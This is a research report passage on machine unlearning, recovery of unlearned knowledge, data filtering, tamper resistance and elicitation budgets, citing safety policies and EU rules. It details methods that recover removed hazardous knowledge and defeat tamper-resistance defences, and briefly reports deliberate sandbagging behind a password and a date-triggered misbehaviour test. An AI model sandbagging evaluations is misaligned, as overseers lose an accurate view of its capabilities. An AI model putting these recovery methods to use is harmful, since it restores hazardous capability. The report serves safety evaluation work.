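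*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared the two kinds of knowledge in models that process both images and text. It matched real faces with invented identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones. During unlearning, the models lost the invented material much sooner than the real material. The paper suggests that invented facts are relatively isolated, while pre-training can entangle a real fact with other knowledge that the developer wants to keep.

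The birthday result comes from a single dataset and was sensitive to its details. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two unlearning methods, gradient difference and random incorrect answers. The comparison of faces and landmarks makes the general warning more credible, but it measured how quickly models forget, not how much they later recover.

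### Recovery by unrelated data

Knowledge can also return when the new training data include none of the unlearned facts. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, using the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. They trained unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on ten examples of material that the unlearning was supposed to preserve, such as general biology.

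The original model scored 64.4%. RMU lowered this to 29.9%, and the ten examples raised it to 61.6%, closing 92% of the gap. With negative preference optimization (NPO), another common unlearning method, the score fell to 29.5% and recovered to 52.7%, or 66% of the gap. A version trained to refuse such questions recovered to 57.0%, so unlearning had no consistent advantage over refusal training. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully.

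For RMU, the ten examples restored about 400 correct answers. The examples were chosen to exclude the subject being tested, so they can't plausibly have taught the model that many facts about it. This recovery is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than fast relearning from the removed material would be.

The argument still depends on how unrelated the examples are. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that the material to forget and the material to keep may overlap, so that training on one teaches some of the other. General biology could help a model work out a few of the 400 answers, but it is unlikely to account for most of them.

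Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, investigated which features of further training data bring unlearned knowledge back. They unlearned ten of TOFU's invented authors from a Llama 2 model and tested whether it could give their full names. They then compared further training on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, which even contained their names, with training on questions asking for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions.

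After 50 steps of unlearning by reversed gradients, training on the questions about the same authors didn't recover any of the names, while training on the questions about different authors recovered names within a few updates. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers, such as "The full name of the author is", and had suppressed the names less. Once the model relearned the phrasing, it could produce the names again.

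Rewording the questions in many different ways before unlearning made the unlearning act more evenly on the phrasing and the names, and after 50 steps none of the names returned. The result is promising, but it concerns facts that the model had learned through fine-tuning, which is the easier case.

Training on unrelated data generally undoes less of the unlearning than training on the unlearned subject. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found this difference using unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. A tester who trains only on unrelated data may therefore miss knowledge that Deeb and Roger's method would reveal.

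### Where the knowledge remains

Studies of models' internal workings suggest why unlearning is often incomplete. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) starts from a common account of how a transformer stores facts. In each layer, one set of weights holds many value vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that carry information. The rest of the layer calculates a coefficient for each vector that sets how strongly the vector contributes to the output. A model could therefore stop producing a fact because the vectors changed or because their coefficients became too small.

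Hong and colleagues made Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B unlearn well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter. They then restored different parts of the models to their original state and scored how closely the outputs returned to normal, with 1 meaning full recovery. Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in only the last two or three layers gave scores of 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention together gave more than 0.9.

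The high scores are less informative than they look, because the original model's coefficients in its last layers already reflect what it recalled in earlier layers. Copying them into the unlearned model may therefore supply the answer. The low score for the value vectors is better evidence that unlearning did not erase the facts by changing those vectors. If it had, restoring the original ones should have had some effect, unless the damage to the coefficients hid it.

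Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough for a person to read the knowledge from the weights. Each two-layer network learned a logical formula with several clauses and had to output "yes" whenever all the variables in at least one clause were true. The researchers treated each clause as a separate piece of knowledge, erased one, and made sure the network still recognised the others.

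A clause counted as recovered when the network again detected 80% of its cases. After erasure by reversed gradients, training on the erased clause restored it in a median of 7 passes through the data. Training on only the other clauses took a median of 37 passes when it worked, and failed within 60 passes in 54% of runs. A second method erased a clause by strengthening it in a copy of the network and subtracting the resulting change from the original weights. Recovery then took a median of 10 passes when training on the erased clause and 14 when training on only the others, which failed in 17% of runs. Networks distilled without the erased clause never recovered it from training on the other clauses.

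Both kinds of erasure had left the direction of the weights almost unchanged, so a small change to the weights could undo them. Kodama and colleagues compared the change that erased a clause with the change later training made to the same weights. On average, between 91% and 100% of the later change lay along the line of the erasure, even when the training data didn't include the erased clause. They conclude that the training reversed the erasure rather than shifting the weights at random.

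For a clause with four variables, a random change would average only about 42% on this measure, so chance is a poor explanation. However, the measure gives the same value whether the weights move back or further away, and only the recovered performance indicates which happened. The variables in a clause also play interchangeable roles, so any training that raised or lowered their weights together would score close to 100%, whether or not it retraced the erasure. Kodama and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to large models.

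### When the knowledge doesn't come back

If fine-tuning a model on some facts recovers other, independent facts, that is strong evidence that unlearning left the information in the weights. Failure to recover them could mean that the information is gone or that the test was too weak to find it. Deeb and Roger therefore tried their method on a model they knew still contained the knowledge. They taught the model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the first half still contained all of them.

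Researchers made the hidden birthdays harder to recover by training the model to remember other birthdays from the same list. The model then had to conceal particular people's birthdays and couldn't just refuse all birthday questions. Its accuracy was 35% on the birthdays it was supposed to forget and 82% on the ones it was trained to remember. Retraining it on some of the hidden birthdays raised its accuracy on the rest of the hidden ones to 83%.

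The method passed this check, but Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if each fact is hidden in a different part of the model's weights, because uncovering one fact would then not help uncover the others. They also tested RepNoise, a technique meant to make a model resist harmful fine-tuning. They tried more training settings than usual, and some restored full accuracy. A tester who tried fewer settings could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

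Several newer methods resist recovery in their developers' tests. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports accuracy below 40% after five passes of retraining on data similar to the unlearned material, compared with about 50% for other methods and about 35% for guessing. The result is consistent with removal, but it covers only one kind of retraining. TAR also resisted most, but not all, of the changes that Che and colleagues tried.

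*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) proposes a reason why earlier methods failed. In 50 unlearning runs, fine-tuning could not restore what the model forgot before its performance on other material began to suffer, but it could usually restore what the model forgot afterward. Robustness could collapse after a disruption of only 0.1%, and the paper attributes the high recovery that Deeb and Roger found to their allowing 5%. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers found the threshold by trial and error on the same runs. It needs testing on other models, with retraining by people who are trying to break it.

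A model may also fail to recover unlearned material because the unlearning has ruined the model. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) therefore check both whether the unlearned material returns and whether the model loses other abilities. In some of their runs, repeated unlearning requests caused a general collapse that relearning couldn't repair. Developers want a model to permanently lose the chosen material without other damage. Xu and colleagues found this very hard to achieve, and report one case that seemed to meet this goal.

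### Facts and skills

Deeb and Roger's method works best for separate facts. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn programming, and a tester retrains it on 628 programming problems. If the model then solves new problems, the training may have uncovered its old skill or taught it to program again. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it would be hard to find two sets of programming problems that share little information. Even from WMDP, they removed near-duplicates and questions that tested skills, such as working out what a piece of code returns. This left only 785 of 3,260 questions, although most of the excluded ones probably wouldn't have compromised the test.

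It is also harder to specify what a model should keep when it loses a skill. Xu and colleagues tried to make Qwen2.5-7B unlearn mathematical problem solving and found no well-defined set of material to protect. Mathematics draws on reading, logic and planning, which the model needs for many other tasks.

Fine-tuning on unrelated data can show that a skill survived unlearning, but not that it was removed. If a few encyclopedia articles restored a model's ability to program, the ability must have survived, because the articles could hardly have taught it. If the articles had no effect, the tester would have to train the model on programming examples and judge whether it improved faster than those examples could explain. Even very fast improvement wouldn't prove that the skill had survived, because a model that still understands logic and algebra might learn to program again from very little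 data.

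## Comparison with models that never learned the material

The strongest available test of whether unlearning removed the material is to compare how quickly the unlearned model and a control model learn it under the same fine-tuning. The control is trained on the same original data, except for the material. If the unlearned model improves faster, something useful probably remained in its weights. If the two improve at the same rate, the unlearning probably removed the material.

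Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions about viruses, and three developers each use a different method to make a copy unlearn the subject. A tester counts how many examples each copy needs to reach 60%.

| Model | Score before fine-tuning | Examples needed to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 0 |
| Never trained on viruses | 26% | 2,000 |
| Unlearned, method A | 26% | 40 |
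| Unlearned, method B | 26% | 1,900 |
| Unlearned, method C | 26% | 9,000 |

The last four models are equally bad at the test before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their scores alone which of them still contain the material. Method A left most of it in place, because the model needed only 40 examples, compared with 2,000 for a model that never learned the material. The result for method B is what we would expect if the material had been removed, since a difference of 100 examples could easily come from the choice of examples or the random seed.

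Method C can't have removed more than all of the knowledge, so it must have made the model harder to train. This makes method B's result harder to interpret too, because a method could leave half the knowledge in the weights and also slow down training, and the two effects might roughly cancel. The tester can check for a general slowdown by teaching both models another new subject, though this would miss a slowdown that affects only learning about viruses.

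Unlearned image generators have sometimes relearned forgotten material faster than a control model retrained without it, and sometimes slower. In *UNO* (2025), unlearned models of handwritten digits recovered less of the forgotten class after 50 updates than the control did. With photographs of celebrities, every unlearned model recovered more than the control.

### Identical answers, different learning curves

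In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that behaves exactly like one that never learned the material also learns like it. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a control model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

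When fine-tuned on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than a model that had never learned it. The same was true of a model that had learned multiplication and division. Testing the models' answers before fine-tuning could not have predicted this, because the answers were nearly the same.

Lee and colleagues also trained a randomly initialised model to copy the same control, and this model learned Korean about as slowly as the control did. It had been trained only on the control's outputs, which contained almost no Korean, whereas the bilingual model had started with Korean in its weights.

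This suggests that a developer could improve ordinary unlearning by applying any standard method and then distilling the result into a fresh model. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods. The fresh models relearned the material much more slowly than the unlearned models they were distilled from, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where the unlearned model still got 6.8% of the unwanted problems right and only 62% of the wanted ones.

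Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model is lost, and β sets the strength of the noise. Larger values of α slowed relearning but made the repair take more compute. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the repair took 60% to 80% as much compute as that retraining. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

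The method did less well on Gemma 2 2B, an existing model from Google. It slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but it also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they didn't repair the model for long enough, since they used only 0.015% as much data as its original training.

### Filtering the pre-training data

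The direct way to get a model that never learned something is to remove that material from its pre-training data. In the largest public experiment of this kind, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons.

Their filter has two stages, a list of terms and a small classifier. To build the list, they used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the unwanted topics, which produced 6,178 terms such as "coronaviruses" and "viral evolution". Any document with two or more of these terms went to the classifier, and they removed the ones it flagged. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, which was about 8% of the pre-training documents and 9%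 of the mid-training documents. Even the most compute-intensive version increased the compute used by less than 1%.

The models answered WMDP biology questions, excluding those that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model scored 43%, and the model trained on strictly filtered data scored 35%. When the models had to rate each answer separately, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered one 24%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Filtering hardly changed the models' general knowledge.

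O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 24,453 papers about the missing topics, making two passes that took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models resisted learning the material throughout. Earlier safeguards, added after pre-training, had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

The filtered models can also serve as controls for circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues applied to the unfiltered model. After fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken model quickly regained its knowledge of the hazardous topics. The filtered models didn't improve after the same fine-tuning, so the articles can't have taught that knowledge.

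A filtered model is an imperfect control, because no filter removes exactly the right documents. On a labelled test set, the list of terms caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. A control that has also missed related biology will learn the subject more slowly, so an unlearned model may seem to have kept the removed knowledge when it only knows more about neighbouring subjects. If the filter misses unwanted documents, the control starts with some of the knowledge it is supposed to lack, which can hide what the unlearned model kept.

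The results also depend on the data and computing power an attacker can obtain. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used one token for every 1,800 in the original training. They think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

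An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model if they can put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

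### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering requires someone to label the data correctly before training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and delete it afterwards. Their method has three steps:

- When the model trains on text labelled as unwanted, only the reserved parameters change.
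- When it trains on some of the text labelled as safe, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The remaining text, which may include unlabelled unwanted material, trains the whole network as usual. Much of what the network learns from that material still ends up in the reserved part, because that part already processes the subject. In one test, a model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the reserved part was deleted, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many.

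Shilov and colleagues also trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and measured how much biology text each needed to predict biology as well as a model trained on everything.

| How biology was removed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related sciences | 92 million |
| Deleting reserved parameters | 92 million |

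The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the last three models had to train on most of that amount to catch up. The RMU model needed about a seventh as many tokens as either kind of control, so RMU clearly left much of the biology knowledge in place.

The model with deleted parameters was also slightly worse at general text, which may have slowed its learning. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models stopped early to match its general ability, its curve eventually met that of the model filtered only for biology. The method therefore seems to come close to filtering. However, it has been tried only on small models, and the researchers measured prediction loss rather than the ability to do anything dangerous.

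*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning. The model has two adapters, one to keep and one to discard. When the training program detects an unintended behaviour, it updates only the adapter to discard and doubles the update so that the total amount of learning stays about the same.

### Slower than a model that never learned

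Some methods make a model learn a subject more slowly than one that has never seen it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pre-training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of these documents for one suppression step, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how many tokens of PubMed, a collection of medical papers, each billion-parameter model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

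| Treatment | PubMed tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pre-training | 2.09 million |

Suppression made relearning about 20 times slower than filtering alone. Part of the difference may be that the filter missed some medical text and suppression removed what the model learned from it. But the suppressed model had also trained on medical documents that the filtered model had not, so its weights could contain more information about them even though it relearns more slowly. The extra compute an attacker needs is also small. Training a billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens takes about two minutes on a chip that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

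O'Brien and colleagues had less success when they tried to strengthen the effect of filtering by training filtered models on deliberately false biology. This seemed to slow relearning slightly but often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

Other methods try to slow relearning directly. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) does this for image classifiers and measures success by how long a model takes to relearn.

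TAR, the best-known method of this kind for language models, trains a model to resist fine-tuning attacks by simulating them during training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), its developers tested its biosecurity safeguards against 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They report that it resisted many of these attacks but was less reliable against adapters and some learning rates that it had not trained against. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use TAR, citing Che and colleagues' finding that it damaged fluency and similar problems in another independent study.

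Trying more training settings can also break defences other than RepNoise. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that none of the well-known unlearning methods it tested prevented relearning once the attacker tried enough learning rates. It also tested SpecDef, a method that slows fine-tuning, and found that it made a Llama model about equally hard to train whether or not the model had first unlearned the material. This resistance therefore doesn't depend on the knowledge being absent. Results from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by running the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models.

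### Changing the speed without changing the model's answers

A change to a model's weights can alter how fast it learns without changing its outputs. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by two weights, q and k, so its output depends only on their product. The pairs q = 1, k = 1 and q = 8, k = ⅛ give the same outputs. But a small gradient step changes the product by an amount proportional to q² + k², which is 2 for the first pair and about 64 for the second. With the same learning rate, the second model initially learns about 32 times as fast.

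In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rescaled pairs of weights in the attention layers of two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, multiplying one set by a factor and dividing the other by it. They then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology questions for 293 steps, with three runs of each.

| Model | Scaling factor | Steps to 60% on training questions (median) | Final score on new questions |
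|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 42.7% |

The unfiltered model in the last row still has all its original knowledge, because rescaling doesn't change its answers. Yet it took longer to reach 60% than the model that never had that knowledge. A tester who relied on learning speed would have mistaken the unfiltered model for the one that lacked the knowledge.

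Rosati and colleagues' runs don't support their stronger claim that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported is simply an artifact of how the weights were scaled. The runs used far fewer steps and plain gradient descent, and other training methods respond differently to rescaling. Even with a scaling that helped it, the filtered model finished 6 points behind the unfiltered one on new questions, although with three runs that gap is uncertain.

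Their result does mean that testers should try several scalings, learning rates and training methods on each model and compare the models' fastest learning curves, because an attacker can rescale the weights with almost no compute. Lee and colleagues did part of this by using the learning rate that worked best for the attacker at each number of steps.

Rosati and colleagues also describe a toy model that keeps information while appearing to forget it. Its only weight starts at zero. One harmful example moves the weight to +0.5 or −0.5, depending on the answer, and each later harmless example halves it. After ten harmless examples, the weight is about 0.0005 or −0.0005. The model's output is almost zero in both cases, but the answer can still be read from the sign of the weight, so under Deeb and Roger's definition no information has been removed.

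### What a filtered model still has

Even a model that has never seen a subject may learn it quickly, because it has learned so much else. The filtered model in *DETER* needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, or about six seconds of training on the same chip, to predict them as well as the unfiltered model did. It can't have learned much medicine from the equivalent of a few dozen papers, so it probably learned mainly how medical papers are written, which lowers the loss on all of them. Shilov and colleagues' models needed hundreds of times more text to catch up on biology, so "relearned" can mean very different things depending on the test.

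Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report that removing individual medical tokens from the pre-training data set their largest models back by a factor of 7,000 in computing power on medical text. That setback is large if the model has to learn medicine from general text, but much smaller for someone who has medical papers, as the 230,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's test of the same technique suggest. Rathi and Radford also found that developers could still train these models to behave as intended on medical topics, so the models must have kept some ability to recognise those topics.

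*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compared 3-billion-parameter models trained with and without viral proteins. It scored their predictions about viral proteins by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking. Before fine-tuning, the model trained without viral proteins scored 0.116 lower. After both models received the same fine-tuning on laboratory measurements, it still scored 0.063 lower. Training it on the withheld proteins closed the gap completely.

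So a filtered model can lack the material and still have the capability under the budgeted definition. The *Deep Ignorance* models apparently still fall short when the budget allows 305 million tokens of specialist papers, but they can answer many of the questions when it allows one relevant abstract in the prompt, because filtering did not remove their ability to read and reason. A developer who calls the capability absent should therefore say whether the model never learned the facts or whether nobody could supply them within the budget.

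The comparison is hardest to apply to skills. A developer can remove papers about particular viruses and keep the rest of biology, but most of what a model needs for hacking is ordinary programming. A model trained without any code would be a poor control, because it would have to learn programming as well as hacking. A model trained on all code except known attacks might learn to hack from a few examples. If so, a model that had undergone unlearning could relearn hacking just as fast and pass the comparison, even though a few examples would be enough to restore the skill.

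Filtering may not work at all for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that another project's models, trained on data from which toxic and harmful content had been filtered out, weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, whereas a model doesn't need specialist knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request.

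## How large the budget should be

A model that never learned a subject may still pass a test on it if the budget is large enough, so the tester has to choose a limit. Dollars are a convenient unit for this limit.

### Four ways to set the limit

The most direct way to set the budget is to choose an actor and allow the resources that actor could use. A customer writing prompts for a weekend, a criminal group with $50,000 and a government laboratory would each get a different budget, and the results would show which of them could use the model for the task. This suits safety testing because a latent capability does harm only if someone has the resources to unlock it.

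However, if a well-funded group fine-tunes an open-weight model and posts the result, a hobbyist can get the same capability by downloading it. A budget for hobbyists therefore has to include anything that richer groups are likely to publish. Costs also fall over time. If the price of a change halves every year, one that costs $8 million today will cost $1 million in three years. A developer that keeps its weights private can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict access if the results get worse. Before an open release, it would have to predict what the whole research community will discover, which no test team is large enough to do.

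A second way to set the budget is to allow a fixed share of what the original training cost. The developer knows this figure, and a small share is far less than it would cost to train a comparable model, so any success must rely heavily on the original model. It also seems reasonable to expect a company that spends $100 million on a model to spend a few percent of that on checking whether it is dangerous.

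But the share is unrelated to what attackers can spend. One percent of a $1 billion training run is $10 million, while 1% of a $1 million run is $10,000. If a developer learns to train an equally capable model at a tenth of the cost, the budget falls by 90%, even though attackers can spend as much as before. The problem is worst for a small model trained cheaply on a larger model's answers, like the one *Tina* started from. The budget for such a model could be too small to detect abilities that an ordinary criminal group could unlock.

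Even a budget set at a small share of a model's earlier training can allow a lot of fine-tuning. For Olmo 3 7B, 1% of the tokens used before post-training is 61 billion, more than its entire post-training used. Under a 1% token budget, everything the model learned in post-training would therefore count as a capability of the base model.

A third way is to compare the cost of unlocking the capability with the cost of getting it without the model. Suppose it costs $10,000, perhaps 0.01% of the training cost, to fine-tune a language model to play chess well. Free chess programs already play better, so the model saves a chess player no money. But if a dangerous task costs $300,000 with the model and $3 million without it, the model saves $2.7 million. This comparison is a good measure of what releasing the model changes, though someone still has to decide how large a saving is too large.

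Testers rarely know what an attack would cost without the model, because they would have to find the cheapest alternative. This baseline also changes with each release. If five open-weight models in a row each cut the cost of an attack by 20%, no single reduction looks dramatic, but together they cut the cost by two-thirds.

The last option is to stop where the elicitation curve flattens and more spending no longer helps. The tester then doesn't have to guess what attackers can afford or what the alternatives cost. But some curves never flatten, and others can rise again after a plateau. A tester who sees no improvement between $5,000 and $50,000 might stop and miss a jump at $200,000. A plateau is better used as a sign that one method has reached its limit and that the tester should try another.

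For safety tests, the best basis for the budget is the resources of the actor of concern, because the result then indicates what that actor could do with the model. Testers should also report how much the model saves the actor, since an actor who can already do the task without it gains little. A fixed share of the training budget works better as a minimum that a developer promises to spend on testing than as a definition of what the model can do.

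### What people could do and what the model might do

Testers elicit capabilities for two purposes, which call for different budgets. The first is to put an upper limit on what people could achieve by fine-tuning a model, prompting it or connecting it to tools, with a test team standing in for the attackers. The second is to put an upper limit on what the model itself might do in deployment, where some input could bring out an ability it didn't show in testing. For this, testers use a retrained or specially prompted model to represent how the original might behave at its worst.

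When the concern is misuse by attackers, the budget should be at least as large as theirs, and it doesn't matter whether fine-tuning or prompting elicits an existing capability or teaches a new one. A team of 100 full-time specialists probably has more skill and labour than any lone terrorist, and it can read the same published research. If that team can't make the model useful for an attack, a lone attacker using the methods available at the time probably can't either.

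When the concern is the model's own behaviour, nobody is going to teach it any skill it lacks. The budget should be large enough to overcome whatever makes the model underperform, such as deliberate sandbagging, a leftover reluctance to do harm or a habit of imitating less capable humans, but not large enough to teach the skill, which would make the result useless. For example, a tester might want to know whether a model would behave badly on seeing a certain date. Training on examples of that behaviour would produce it in almost any language model, including very weak ones.

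In the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuning raised one model's score on hacking exercises by about 22 points more than entering its password did. An attacker who can fine-tune the model benefits from the whole gain, but counting all of it would overstate the model's hidden capability.

Testers can reduce the risk of teaching the model the tested skill by training it on tasks unlike those in the test. But if the model underperforms only on the test tasks, this training may not fix the underperformance, as happened with the same model. A control model is therefore especially useful for the second purpose.

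The modification class differs too. For attackers with access to the weights, it includes fine-tuning. For a deployed model, it includes the long documents, tools and stored notes it will have in normal use. If the model will also be able to start training runs, as a system that does AI research might, its own budget includes fine-tuning and may be larger than an attacker's.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, addresses the second purpose separately in its reports on catastrophic risk. One of the main claims in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but the report lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

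### Anthropic's budgets

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, set the budget at less than 1% of a model's total training cost. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. A model reached the third level, ASL-3, if it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. The model qualified if it could do either immediately or after further work within that budget, using the best elicitation techniques that Anthropic knew of, including fine-tuning, prompting and tools.

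Anthropic expected that anyone with this budget could almost certainly reverse a model's safety training. Refusals therefore had little bearing on whether a model reached ASL-3, which was meant to describe the model's underlying knowledge and abilities.

The 2023 policy also limited how much testers would spend on running the model. For tests of autonomy, Anthropic planned to allow about $1,000 per attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because Anthropic thought that someone could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. A model with exactly that success rate would pass only about 65% of the time, so the rule would miss some models it was meant to identify. Ten attempts at each of the policy's five sample tasks would cost at most $50,000, or 1% of the cost of a $5 million training run.

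Because elicitation is imprecise, Anthropic added a safety margin. It planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence.

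A generous budget in a policy doesn't guarantee that testers use it. In the same review, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques that require no training, such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best). Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. An employee who had worked on the policy wrote more precisely, in a comment on the online post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were far enough below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. Anthropic also extended the time between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushing elicitation.

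The company has since rewritten the policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, sets its weapons thresholds according to who might use the model. For existing chemical and biological weapons, the threshold concerns individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, it concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from top universities. A model crosses the second threshold if it can replace the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit.

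These thresholds combine two of the four methods, since they name an actor and compare what that actor could do with and without the model. To keep the baseline fixed, Anthropic suggests imagining a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The original policy similarly left other companies' language models out of the baseline, so that no company could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to another company's.

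A budget based on an actor's resources is harder to turn into a test than one set as a percentage. A team with millions of dollars could pay for a lot of fine-tuning, but it would also need the money for laboratory work. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and instead asks developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe.

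### Legal responsibility in the European Union

European law uses a much larger figure for a different purpose, which is to decide when a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes a provider of it. The AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, places much of the responsibility for such a model on its provider, normally the company that developed it. The European Commission (2025) has issued guidelines on how the Act applies to these models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model can become a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

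The law firms that have summarised the guidelines treat the one-third figure as a rule of thumb for a broader test. In CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, that test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If a company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives the threshold as a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, the category with the heaviest duties, and a third of 10²³ for other models. On chips that perform 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $3 an hour, that compute would cost about $28 million and $280,000 respectively.

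Very few fine-tuning runs are this large. For Olmo 3 7B, one-third of the original training would be about 2 trillion tokens, 45 times as many as in its whole post-training. A company that crosses the threshold takes on duties that mostly concern its own modification, such as documenting the additional data. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that anyone who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must meet all the systemic-risk obligations, including notifying the Commission.

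The one-third rule determines who is responsible for a modified model, and it should not be used to limit what counts as the original model's capability. Someone could fine-tune an open-weight model on 200 examples for a few dollars and get a useful hacking tool. This would take far less compute than the threshold, but the original model would still count as having the capability under almost any reasonable budget. A company that used half of the original compute to teach a model to write better Hungarian would probably become a provider without unlocking anything dangerous.

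Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, says the threshold applies only to companies other than the original provider. Any further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's life cycle, however much compute it uses. The Commission needs a rule that keeps responsibility with the original developer. Harding and Sharadin, who want to know what a particular set of weights can do, count every fine-tuned model as a new one.

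| Rule | Limit | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Less than 1% of total training cost | Whether a model reaches ASL-3 |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy, new chemical or biological weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Whether the model needs stronger protections |
| European Commission's guidelines | More than one-third of the original training compute | Whether a company that modifies a model becomes a provider |

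### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

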